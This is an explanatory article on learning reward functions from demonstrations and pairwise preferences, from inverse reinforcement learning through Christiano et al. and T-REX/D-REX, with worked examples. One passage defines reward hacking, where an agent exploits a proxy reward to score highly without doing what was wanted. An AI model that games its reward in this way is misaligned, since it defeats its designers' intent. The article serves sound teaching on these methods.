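# Learning a reward model from pairwise preferences over trajectories

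## Reinforcement learning, and inferring a reward from demonstrations

Preference-based reward learning trains an agent (a program or robot that acts in some environment) on a task for which nobody has written down a measure of success. A person looks at two short stretches of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A function fitted to many such choices assigns a number to every step of behaviour, and the agent learns to behave in ways that earn high numbers. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled the method up to Atari games and simulated robots, with people comparing video clips one to two seconds long.

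Learning a reward model from pairwise preferences grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations of the task. Many of the techniques for learning from comparisons appeared there first, as did several of the difficulties.

### Agents, policies and returns

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation from its environment at each step and responds with an action, and the environment then changes. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from its observations, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of observations and actions, and a segment is a short stretch of a trajectory. In the standard set-up, the environment also supplies a number at each step, called the reward. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually discounted so that a reward arriving $t$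 steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning methods adjust the policy by trial and error to raise its expected return.

Suppose a robot vacuum can be either in the hall or at its charging dock. It has two actions, "go to the hall" and "go to the dock", which always work, and choosing its current location means staying there. It receives a reward of 1 for each step at the dock and 0 for each step in the hall, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If it starts in the hall and always goes to the dock, its return is $0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$. If it starts at the dock and stays there, its return is 10. If it stays in the hall forever, its return is 0. A learning algorithm that starts with none of this information would try both actions, find that going to the dock leads to more reward, and shift the policy towards that action.

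The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from starting in situation $s$ and following policy $\pi$. For the vacuum that heads for its dock, $V$ is 9 in the hall and 10 at the dock. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ first and following $\pi$ afterwards. For the same vacuum, staying in the hall for one step before leaving has an action value of $0 + 0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$, and leaving at once has an action value of $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. A policy is optimal when, in every situation, no action has a higher action value than the one the policy chooses.

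Papers on inverse reinforcement learning mostly use states instead of observations. A state describes the situation completely enough that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the state and the chosen action. The field's standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the transition probabilities, a discount factor and a reward.

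### When nobody can write the reward down

All of this assumes that there is a reward. A video game comes with a score, but Christiano and colleagues open with two robot tasks that don't, cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it isn't clear what function of camera pixels and joint angles would measure how well an egg is scrambled. A designer can write a simpler function that roughly tracks the goal, but the robot may then find behaviour that scores highly on that function without being what anyone wanted. This is known as reward hacking.

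Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same difficulty in highway driving. A driver weighs following distance, speed, lane position, distance from pedestrians and how often to change lanes. Abbeel and Ng knew how to drive but did not believe they could write down the weights. They add in a footnote that the true reward may be easy to state in English, perhaps as the driver's "personal happiness", but hard to express as a function of states that an algorithm can use. They report that, in practice, engineers adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right.

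Christiano and colleagues reject having a person score every step as it happens, because deep reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience and scoring all of it would take too much human time. The remaining option is to infer the reward from a smaller amount of other evidence that people supply.

### The inverse problem

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, proposed inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the problem of inferring which reward function an agent is optimising. The inputs are records of the agent's behaviour over time and in varied circumstances, records of what it sensed, and a model of its environment. In a Markov decision process, the problem is to infer the reward function $R$ from the transition probabilities and either a policy or trajectories from it.

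Inferring a reward had both a scientific and an engineering motive. The scientific one, according to the LessWrong summary of Russell's reasons, was that animals and people have no visible reward function. Course notes from McGill University (2024) give the foraging of bees as something one might model by inferring a reward. In engineering, the obvious alternative is to copy the demonstrator's actions without inferring a reward. The usual argument against copying, which goes back to Russell and appears in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), is that a small change in the environment can make a copied policy useless, while the reward still applies. If someone moves the vacuum's dock to the kitchen, driving to the old spot no longer helps, but a reward for being at the dock still leads to a good policy after some replanning.

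Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, then characterised every reward under which a given policy is optimal. Suppose there are finitely many states and the reward depends only on the state, so $R$ is a list with one number per state. For each action $a$, let $P_a$ be the table whose entry in row $s$ and column $s'$ is the probability that $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. Assume also that the demonstrator always takes action $a_1$. This loses no generality, because the actions can be renamed separately in each state so that the demonstrated one is always $a_1$.

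The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever $a_1$ leads. For all states at once,

$$V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and the inverse exists because $\gamma$ is below 1. The policy is optimal exactly when $a_1$ has the highest action value in every state, that is, when

$$R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_{a_1}(s,s')\,V(s') \;\ge\; R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_{a}(s,s')\,V(s')$$

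for every state $s$ and every other action $a$. The term $R(s)$ stands on both sides and drops out, and so does the factor $\gamma$. What is left is $P_{a_1}V \ge P_a V$ in every row. Substituting the formula for $V$ gives Ng and Russell's condition:

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 \quad\text{for every other action } a.$$

Each row is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes the set of rewards that satisfy these inequalities and a bound on their size as a convex polytope, a region with flat faces that a computer can search efficiently.

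For the vacuum, list the hall first and the dock second, and let $a_1$ be "go to the dock" and $a_2$ "go to the hall". Then

$$P_{a_1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},\quad P_{a_2} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},\quad (I - 0.9\,P_{a_1})^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 9 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The values are $V(\text{hall}) = R_{\text{hall}} + 9R_{\text{dock}}$ and $V(\text{dock}) = 10R_{\text{dock}}$. Both rows of the condition reduce to $V(\text{dock}) - V(\text{hall}) \ge 0$, which is

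$$R_{\text{dock}} - R_{\text{hall}} \ge 0.$$

So even a complete and flawless record of a vacuum heading for its dock shows only that the dock has a higher reward than the hall. The hall and dock rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 1,000, or even −100 and −99, which penalize both places.

Rewards of 0 and 0 satisfy it as well, and this happens in every environment, because multiplying the matrices by a list of zeros gives zero and the condition asks only for zero or more. An agent that gets nothing whatever it does has no reason to prefer any policy, so every policy is optimal for it, including the demonstrated one. Russell had already remarked in 1998 that the problem is ill-posed, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out, and it stays ill-posed with perfect information about optimal behaviour. More data of the same kind does not help. (Exactly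 which rewards fit the same evidence is a question that returns with comparisons.)

### Choosing among the solutions

Ng and Russell's answer was to add a taste for certain solutions. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* sets out the two heuristics. The first prefers rewards under which the demonstrated action beats the next-best action by a wide margin, on the thought that a good explanation should make the demonstrator's choice clearly right and not barely right. Multiplying every reward by ten would widen any margin tenfold, so the designer also caps the size of each reward at some $R_{\max}$. The second heuristic prefers small rewards, and in particular rewards that are zero in most states. Together they give the problem

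$$\max_R \;\sum_{s} \min_{a \ne a_1} \Big[(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R\Big](s) \;-\; \lambda \sum_s |R(s)|,$$

subject to the optimality condition and to $|R(s)| \le R_{\max}$. The inner minimum picks out the strongest competing action in each state, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the size of the rewards counts against them. With a few auxiliary variables this is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly even with many states.

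The vacuum example is small enough to solve by hand. Each state has only one competing action, with a gap of $R_{\text{dock}} - R_{\text{hall}}$, so the program maximises $2(R_{\text{dock}} - R_{\text{hall}}) - \lambda(|R_{\text{hall}}| + |R_{\text{dock}}|)$. For $\lambda$ below 2, the solution puts the dock at $R_{\max}$ and the hall at $-R_{\max}$. For $\lambda$ above 2, it is zero everywhere, which is the degenerate answer that the heuristics were meant to exclude. The demonstration gives no evidence about whether the hall is unpleasant or merely neutral, and $\lambda$ corresponds to nothing in the vacuum's behaviour, so the linear program's choice among the candidate rewards comes from the designer.

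It also requires a demonstrator who never errs. Suppose the vacuum always moves from the hall to the dock and from the dock back to the hall. For the first move to be optimal, the dock's value must be at least the hall's, and for the second, the hall's value must be at least the dock's. The two values are therefore equal, so the two rewards must be equal too. Only a constant reward makes this behavior exactly optimal, but a constant reward makes every other behavior optimal as well. Real demonstrators often contradict themselves, so the later methods all relax the demand for exact optimality, each making different assumptions about the demonstrator.

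### Matching what the demonstrator's behaviour adds up to

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents three algorithms, the third of which handles the realistic case where the policy is known only through a finite set of observed trajectories. Four years later, Abbeel and Ng took up this case and changed the goal from recovering the true reward to finding a policy that does as well as the demonstrator under that reward, whatever it is.

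They assume that the designer can list the features that matter, such as "the car has just collided" or "the car is in the right lane", and that the true reward is a weighted sum of them, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ is the list of $k$ features, each between 0 and 1, and $w$ is the unknown list of weights, whose absolute values sum to at most 1. The value of a policy then splits into two factors:

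$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t)\Big] = w \cdot \mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big].$$

The vector $\mu(\pi)$, the policy's feature expectations, records how much of each feature the policy accumulates over time. Averaging over demonstrations gives an estimate of the demonstrator's feature expectations without knowledge of $w$. If a learned policy has feature expectations within a distance $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's, its value differs from the demonstrator's by at most $\epsilon$ for every permitted $w$, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Matching the feature expectations is therefore enough to match the demonstrator's performance, even if the weights remain unknown.

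The algorithm gets there by repeated guessing:

1. Start with an arbitrary policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, with $w$ of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is at most $\epsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise treat those weights as the reward, train an optimal policy for it by reinforcement learning, add the policy to the collection, and go back to step 2.

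Suppose the vacuum's features are "in the hall" and "at the dock". A demonstrator who starts in the hall and heads for the dock has feature expectations (1, 9). If the first policy tried is to stay in the hall, its feature expectations are (10, 0). The weights that best separate the two are (−0.71, 0.71), with a margin of about 12.7. An agent trained on those weights goes to the dock and matches (1, 9) exactly, so the margin falls to zero. Larger problems take more rounds. At the end, the designer inspects the policies collected and picks one, or computes the mixture of them that lies closest to the demonstrator. To follow a mixture, the agent draws one policy at random at the start and uses it throughout.

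Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop ends after on the order of $\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}$ rounds, and that $\frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$ demonstrated trajectories suffice for the guarantee to hold with probability $1-\delta$. The second bound is very conservative. For fifteen features, an error of a tenth of the largest possible return and 95 per cent confidence, it comes to about 19,000 trajectories, whereas their driving experiment, which also had fifteen features, used one two-minute demonstration.

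In Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, one of them drove a simulated car on a highway in five styles, including "nice" (avoid collisions above all, prefer the right lane) and "nasty" (hit as many cars as possible). The selected policy visibly reproduced each style. In the nice style, for example, both the demonstrator and the policy spent about 60 per cent of the time in the right lane. The weight on collisions was −0.08 for the nice style and +0.23 for the nasty one. These signs fit the styles, though Abbeel and Ng warn that their theory gives no guarantees about the weights. There was no true reward to score the result against. A second experiment, on a 128-by-128 grid with randomly placed rewards, did allow scoring, and the method came close to the demonstrator's performance after only a few demonstrated trajectories, far fewer than methods that copied actions directly needed.

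In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) observe that many different policies, and many mixtures of policies, produce the same feature expectations, and that Abbeel and Ng give no principle for choosing among them. For example, if a demonstrator drives with moderate care on every trip, a mixture that drives flawlessly on most days and recklessly on the rest could match the demonstrator's feature averages. The two would then score the same under any weighted sum of those features, although most passengers would not consider them equally good.

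### A demonstrator who errs at random

In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the perfect demonstrator with one who usually, but not always, picks a good action. If the reward is $R$, the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a,R)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\alpha Q^*(s,b,R)}},$$

where $Q^*$ is the action value under the best policy for $R$ and $\alpha$ expresses confidence in the demonstrator's skill. At $\alpha = 0$ the demonstrator acts at random. As $\alpha$ grows the demonstrator approaches perfection, and at every level in between a costly mistake is rarer than a cheap one. Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the demonstrator is trying to collect reward and is not exploring, and that the policy does not change over time. The second assumption lets them multiply the probabilities of separate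 observations. Bayes' rule then turns a prior over rewards into a posterior:

$$P(R \mid \text{observations}) \;\propto\; e^{\alpha \sum_i Q^*(s_i, a_i, R)} \,\frac{P(R)}{Z(R)},$$

where $Z(R)$ collects the denominators of the individual choices.

For the vacuum, the action values of "dock" and "hall" differ by $0.9\,d$, where $d = R_{\text{dock}} - R_{\text{hall}}$. With $\alpha = 1$, the probability of choosing the dock is therefore $1/(1 + e^{-0.9d})$, which is 0.86 if $d = 2$ and 0.5 if $d = 0$. The probability that the vacuum chooses the dock five times in a row is about 0.47 when $d = 2$ and 0.03 when $d = 0$, a ratio of fifteen to one. Under Ng and Russell's condition, no amount of data could rule out the all-zero reward. Here, each choice of the dock is evidence against it, because an agent with nothing to gain would choose at random. If one of the five choices is the hall instead,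 the ratio falls to about two and a half to one, which still favors $d = 2$.

The prior makes explicit the assumptions about the reward that were implicit in the linear program's heuristics. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when nothing is known about the reward, a Laplacian prior (sharply peaked at zero) when most states probably carry no reward, and a prior with two peaks for tasks with a few goal states. They show that Ng and Russell's algorithm is a special case of theirs that returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior when the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known.

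The posterior has no closed form, so an algorithm called PolicyWalk samples from it. PolicyWalk takes a random walk over a grid of candidate rewards and keeps track of the optimal policy for the current candidate. At each proposed step it checks whether that policy is still optimal and updates it only if some other action now has a higher value, which takes much less computation than solving the whole problem again. The sampled rewards can then be averaged to choose a policy. For a fixed policy the value is linear in $R$, so the policy with the highest average value over the posterior is the optimal policy for the average reward.

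Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of imperfect demonstrator, one that had stopped learning shortly before it became optimal and one that planned slightly too few steps ahead. The method recovered rewards closer to the truth than Ng and Russell's did, and its policies lost less of the attainable return. Both demonstrators were simulated and nearly competent. Researchers have since worked on reducing the computation that sampling requires, and *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still uses PolicyWalk as a baseline for its own sampler.

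### A demonstrator who chooses whole paths

Ziebart and colleagues went back to matching features and settled its ambiguity with a principle from statistics. Among all the probability distributions over paths that reproduce the demonstrator's average features, take the one with the greatest entropy, the one that is least committed to anything the averages do not imply. When actions have certain outcomes, this distribution has a simple form. A path $\zeta$ with summed features $f_\zeta$ has probability

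$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)},$$

where $\theta$ is the list of reward weights, $\theta \cdot f_\zeta$ is the summed reward along the path, and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by $e$.

This looks like Ramachandran and Amir's model, but an example from Ziebart and colleagues shows how the two differ. Three equally good routes lead from A to B. The road forks at A into route 3 and a branch that later splits into routes 1 and 2. A demonstrator who picks whole paths takes each route a third of the time. A demonstrator who picks one action at a time takes each branch at A half the time, and so takes route 3 on half of all trips and routes 1 and 2 on a quarter each. On the return journey the forks come in a different order, which changes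 the action-by-action probabilities even though the roads are the same. In general, the action-by-action model favours paths with few forks, and the policy with the highest reward need not be the most probable one. Which model is closer to how people drive is an empirical question, and a driver who decides at each junction might well behave as the action-by-action model predicts.

Ziebart and colleagues fit the weights by maximising the probability of the demonstrated paths. The gradient is the demonstrator's average feature counts minus the counts that the current weights predict, so the fitting stops when the two match, and Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee still applies. A large network has too many paths to list, so the algorithm works backwards from the destinations, summing the exponentiated rewards of all continuations from each point. These sums give the probability of each turn,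 and a forward pass then computes the expected traffic on each road. For environments with random transitions, the method is only approximate. A later refinement, maximum causal entropy IRL, handles random transitions properly, and Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

The test was large for 2008, with over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh and a road network of more than 300,000 segments. Ziebart and colleagues fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points. On average, the most likely route under their model shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took. The action-by-action model reached 77.3 per cent, a maximum-margin method 75.3, and predicting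 the fastest route 72.4. The differences are statistically significant, but most of the gain over the fastest route comes from learning a reward from the drivers at all. Modelling noise over whole paths rather than individual actions adds about a point and a half. The experiment measures how well the model predicts the drivers' routes, and it can't show that the method found their true reward, because nobody knows what that reward is.

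### What a demonstration has to be

All these methods need a demonstrator who performs the task well, or at least no worse than the assumed amount of noise allows. In one of Abbeel and Ng's five driving styles, the demonstrator kept to the middle lane, ignored all other cars and crashed into the ones in the way. The learned weight on collisions was about zero (+0.009), against +0.81 for being in the middle lane. These weights accurately describe someone who doesn't care about collisions. But a beginner who dreaded collisions and lacked the skill to steer around them could have left the same two-minute record, and the algorithm would have returned the same weights. The guarantee has the same limit, because a policy that matches the demonstrator's features performs as the demonstrator did and therefore also crashes. The noise models of Ramachandran and Amir and of Ziebart and colleagues allow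 for occasional slips, but a mistake that someone makes every time still looks like a preference.

The demonstrator must also choose actions in a way that resembles the model. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator neither explores nor changes habits, but a taxi driver who tries an unfamiliar street to see where it leads does both. Martin notes in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that people solve the same problem in several ways and are not always consistent. Even a consistent person may plan less far ahead than the algorithm assumes. For example, someone who looks only one step ahead may pass up a large reward four steps away because the first step is unpleasant. An algorithm that assumes long planning will conclude that the distant reward is worth little to them. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu find in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the assumed time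 horizon is critical to the accuracy of the inferred reward. Short-sighted planners did little harm in Ramachandran and Amir's simulations, but their horizon was only slightly too short.

Some tasks cannot be demonstrated because nobody can perform them. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human one. People have no practice at moving six legs or a dozen motors at once, so there is no demonstration to learn from. An unusual body does not always prevent demonstration, though. Arora and Doshi describe a remote-controlled helicopter that learned advanced manoeuvres from an expert pilot's flights, with a reward over 24 features. A helicopter has a small set of controls, and some people have spent years learning to use them.

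Where such controls are missing, a person may still recognize good movement. Course slides from the University of Toronto describe a halfway solution for a four-legged robot that had to cross rough ground. The teachers had the robot walk straight across a fairly simple board, then marked the best foothold near each place where a foot had come down, about twenty in all, and the best path for the body. They never steered the robot themselves or demonstrated a complete sequence of footsteps. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm computed a reward from the marked footholds and path, and the researchers tested it on terrain the robot had not crossed before.

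## Rankings of trajectories as evidence about a reward

The teachers of the four-legged robot judged footholds and left the walking to the robot. A teacher can do even less and just pick the better of two stretches of behaviour. Christiano and colleagues wanted a system that would work on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour, even if they can't produce it themselves.

### What a comparison tells

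People need no skill at a task to compare trajectories, so a lack of skill doesn't distort the reward learned from their comparisons. A beginner driver who dreads collisions but cannot avoid them will still prefer a recorded drive without a crash to one with a crash. According to *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021), cognitive biases also make it hard for people to demonstrate what they prefer, but people can reliably say which of two trajectories is better.

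Rankings also make bad behaviour useful as evidence. Suppose the robot vacuum has a third place to go, a staircase it can fall down, and the true rewards are 1 for the dock, 0 for the hall and −100 for the stairs. A demonstrator who knows these rewards drives to the dock every time. Rewards of 1, 0 and 0 fit those demonstrations equally well, because the dock is still the best option. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (Castro, Li and Zhang, 2019) uses a three-way choice of this kind to prove that an expert's behaviour can hide large differences among the options the expert avoids. An agent trained on the wrong rewards would treat the stairs as no worse than the hall. A single comparison, in which the teacher prefers a clip of the vacuum idling in the hall to a clip of it falling down the stairs, rules those rewards out. It also rules out the all-zero reward, which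 fits every demonstration. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) points out that strict rankings rule out the all-zero reward in general.

A numerical score gives the size of a difference as well as its direction, but the teacher has to keep a consistent scale in mind. Someone who gave the tenth clip a 7 must remember at the thousandth what a 7 looked like, and may have already used the lowest scores when a much worse clip appears. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people to give in some domains, and just as useful for learning.

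A person can also watch the agent live and signal approval or disapproval step by step. Knox and Stone's TAMER works this way and, like the preference methods, fits a reward function to the person's signals. Christiano and colleagues note that TAMER was used on much simpler tasks, where an agent could learn the policy fairly quickly. They also discuss systems by Pilarski and co-workers (2011) and MacGlashan and co-workers (2017) that learn only while the trainer is giving feedback, which is far too slow for Atari games. It is also unclear which behavior a live signal refers to, because the signal comes a moment after whatever prompted it. A teacher comparing two segments can take their time, and the answer clearly refers to those two segments.

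An answer of "left" or "right" to a preference query carries at most one bit of information, while a demonstration of a thousand steps records a thousand choices. When a competent demonstrator is available, it makes sense to use both demonstrations and preference queries. Brown et al. cite two systems that do this, by Ibarz et al. (2018) and Palan et al. (2019).

Pairwise comparisons can also be ambiguous when teachers want different things. Myers and colleagues give the example of a robot putting away a banana on one of three shelves. Suppose half the users rank the shelves top, middle, bottom and the other half rank them in reverse. The votes for any pair of shelves split evenly, as they would if users had no preferences. Full rankings distinguish the two cases, because the divided users give only two of the six possible orders. Building on a theorem by Zhao and co-workers, Myers and colleagues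 show that rankings of $K$ trajectories suffice in general to identify $M$ different rewards when $M \le \lfloor (K-2)/2 \rfloor!$. By this formula, rankings of six trajectories suffice for two groups of teachers, but pairs ($K = 2$) are guaranteed to identify only a single shared reward.

### From inferring preferences to asking about them

Preference elicitation is the long-standing problem in statistical decision theory of finding out what someone prefers and by how much. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, treated inverse reinforcement learning as a case of it. In their model, the demonstrator's utility is the discounted return, and the demonstrator picks actions by the same noisy rule that Ramachandran and Amir used. Ramachandran and Amir had fixed the demonstrator's skill level in advance, but Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis gave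 it its own prior and inferred it together with the reward by sampling from the joint posterior. A mistake can then count as evidence of low skill instead of odd preferences.

The experiments used random decision processes and random mazes, with results averaged over 100 runs. A policy computed from the inferred reward consistently beat the demonstrator, even when the demonstrator was close to optimal. Ng and Russell's linear program, Ramachandran and Amir's method and a game-theoretic method did not, on average, improve on the demonstrator. The agent can beat the demonstrator because it can pursue the inferred preferences without copying the noise in the demonstrations. However, the simulated demonstrators erred exactly as the model assumes, so the experiments don't show how well the method handles human error.

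Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis still use a record of someone acting as their evidence. They don't compare pairs of trajectories or ask questions, and they set aside the problem of choosing informative questions, though their framing naturally suggests asking them. Their framing also allows utilities that are not sums of rewards. For example, an agent collecting coins in a maze could have a utility equal to the logarithm of the number of coins if it gets out and zero if it does not.

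Akrour and co-workers built methods around teachers' preferences in papers from 2011, 2012 and 2014. Christiano and colleagues credit the 2012 and 2014 papers with the basic approach of their own algorithm, learning a reward from comparisons and training a policy on it. The earlier tasks were either small and discrete or continuous with four degrees of freedom, simple enough to assume a reward linear in the averages of hand-made features. The teacher compared whole trajectories, which takes a lot of the teacher's time and does not show which part of a long trajectory was good. Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments used about a hundred times as many comparisons but less than ten times as much human time, so each comparison took less than a tenth as long.

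Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) asked for preferences between short trajectory segments, and Christiano and colleagues follow this method closely. Wilson and co-workers used an unusual reward, which measured how close behaviour came to a target policy they assumed the teacher had in mind. This policy was a linear function of hand-made features. They used Bayesian inference to find the most probable target and generated trajectories from it directly, without reinforcement learning. They also assumed that they could reset the system to any state, so that both segments in a question could start from the same state. Without resets, a clip of the vacuum may look better merely because it began next to the dock. Christiano and colleagues dropped this assumption because a complicated robot could never reach most randomly chosen states.

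Wilson and co-workers drew synthetic answers to their questions from their own Bayesian model instead of asking people. This tests whether the inference recovers a target when the model of the teacher is right, but not whether the model accurately describes how people answer. Christiano and colleagues therefore doubt that the method would work with real people.

*Learning rewards for robotic ultrasound scanning using probabilistic temporal ranking* (Burke, Lu and colleagues, 2020) describes another early application, in which Sugiyama and co-workers (2012) used annotators' ratings of sample dialogues to train a preference-based reward model for controlling a dialogue system. Ratings can be used as comparisons because, whenever two dialogues have different ratings, the higher-rated one is the better of the two. Burke and colleagues criticise this whole family of methods for the amount of labelling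 it requires.

One way to reduce the labelling is to choose the questions well. Sadigh, Dragan, Sastry and Seshia did this for robots in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), with linear rewards. The linear case has a simple geometry. Let $\Phi(\tau)$ be the summed features of trajectory $\tau$ and $w$ the unknown weights. If the teacher prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ and makes no mistake, then

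$$w \cdot \big(\Phi(\tau_1) - \Phi(\tau_2)\big) > 0 .$$

For the vacuum, a clip's features are the numbers of steps spent in the hall, at the dock and on the stairs. A clip with two steps in the hall has features $(2, 0, 0)$, and a clip with one step in the hall and one on the stairs has $(1, 0, 1)$. A preference for the first clip implies $w_{\text{hall}} > w_{\text{stairs}}$. In general, each answer cuts the space of weights with a plane and rules out the weights on one side.

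Myers and colleagues choose questions by information gain, the amount by which an answer should reduce uncertainty about the weights. Another rule is to pick the question that should discard the largest volume of weights, but they object that this can favour uninformative questions when answers are noisy. With two nearly identical trajectories, for example, the answer is close to a coin toss whatever the weights are, so the information gain is close to zero. Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable (NP-hard) even for a single linear reward, so they choose one question at a time and admit that this can fall far short of the best sequence.

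### Learning to outperform the demonstrator

All these methods need somebody to compare or rate behaviour for the learner, but sometimes a ranking can be derived from existing data. Castro and colleagues had a year of GPS records from 5,000 taxis in Hangzhou and ranked the drivers by how much of the day they spent without a passenger. Their algorithm describes each driver by feature expectations, as Abbeel and Ng did, and looks for reward weights that preserve this ranking with the widest possible gaps between ranks.

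They first tested the algorithm on a 16-by-16 grid whose even rows were better than its odd rows, which could not be inferred from the optimal policy alone. Given the optimal policy and three lower ranks of behaviour, the algorithm learned to prefer even rows. Its policies did at least 20 per cent better, relative to the true optimum, than those from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. The comparison was uneven because one of the lower-ranked policies kept to the even rows and another to the odd rows, and Abbeel and Ng's algorithm was given neither. So the result is better evidence that ranked bad behaviour is useful than that this algorithm is a good way to use it. Castro wrote the paper in 2011, put it away after the NIPS conference rejected it, and posted it nearly unchanged in 2019 after Daniel Brown asked how to cite the proof.

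*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo, Nagarajan and Niekum, 2019) introduced T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), which trains a neural network on demonstrations ranked from worst to best. The network gives each state a reward, and training adjusts the network so that better trajectories have higher summed rewards, using the same logistic choice model as Christiano and colleagues. An agent then learns to maximise the reward without further human help. The hope is that the differences between poor and fair demonstrations also distinguish fair demonstrations from behaviour better than any of them.

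The simulated robot locomotion experiments compared T-REX with BCO, which copied the single best demonstration, and GAIL, an imitation method that used all of them. GAIL was also given the demonstrator's actions, which T-REX does not need. On two of the three tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper, T-REX did significantly better than its demonstrations at every stage tested.

Brown and colleagues then asked when a learned reward can be expected to do this. Let $J$ be the expected return under the true reward, $\pi^*$ the best policy and $\mathcal{D}$ the demonstrations. For linear rewards with weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1, they prove that the learned policy beats the demonstrator if

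$$J(\pi^*) - J(\mathcal{D}) \;>\; \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the largest gap between the learned policy and $\pi^*$ in any feature's discounted count, and $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the largest error of the learned reward in any state. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\gamma$ is 0.9, no state's reward is off by more than 0.05, and the feature counts match exactly. The right-hand side is then 1, a tenth of the largest possible return, so the demonstrator has to fall short of the optimum by more than that. Nobody can check the condition in practice without the true reward. What it does make plain is that mediocre demonstrators are easier to beat than good ones, and that the accuracy of the reward decides how mediocre they have to be.

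Rankings help make the inferred reward more accurate. A complete ranking of all policies identifies the best one, so the set of linear rewards consistent with the ranking is never larger than the set consistent with knowing only the best policy. Brown and colleagues also calculate that if comparisons cut the space of possible reward weights at random, each cut halves the remaining volume, so seven cuts remove about 99 per cent of the original volume. Real comparisons do not make random cuts, as they acknowledge, and comparisons of two similar pairs of trajectories may cut the space in almost the same place.

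Their algorithm, D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), doesn't need a person to rank trajectories. It first trains a policy to copy the demonstrations, then runs that policy with increasing amounts of noise. At noise level $\epsilon$, the agent takes a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and the copied policy's action otherwise. D-REX ranks every trajectory with less noise above every trajectory with more, and passes the ranking to T-REX. The method relies on the copied policy being much better than random behaviour and getting steadily worse with noise. Brown and colleagues measured performance at different noise levels and found that it mostly fell as noise increased.

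The demonstrations came from partly trained agents and consisted of one 1,000-step trajectory for each robot and ten games for each Atari title. D-REX generated 100 ranked trajectories per task from these demonstrations. The table gives returns under the true reward. The D-REX figures are for the best of three training runs, averaged over 20 trials.

| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | D-REX |
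|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,029 | 1,168 | 2,072 |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 188 | 973 |
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 94.7 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134 | 247.9 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | −9.5 |
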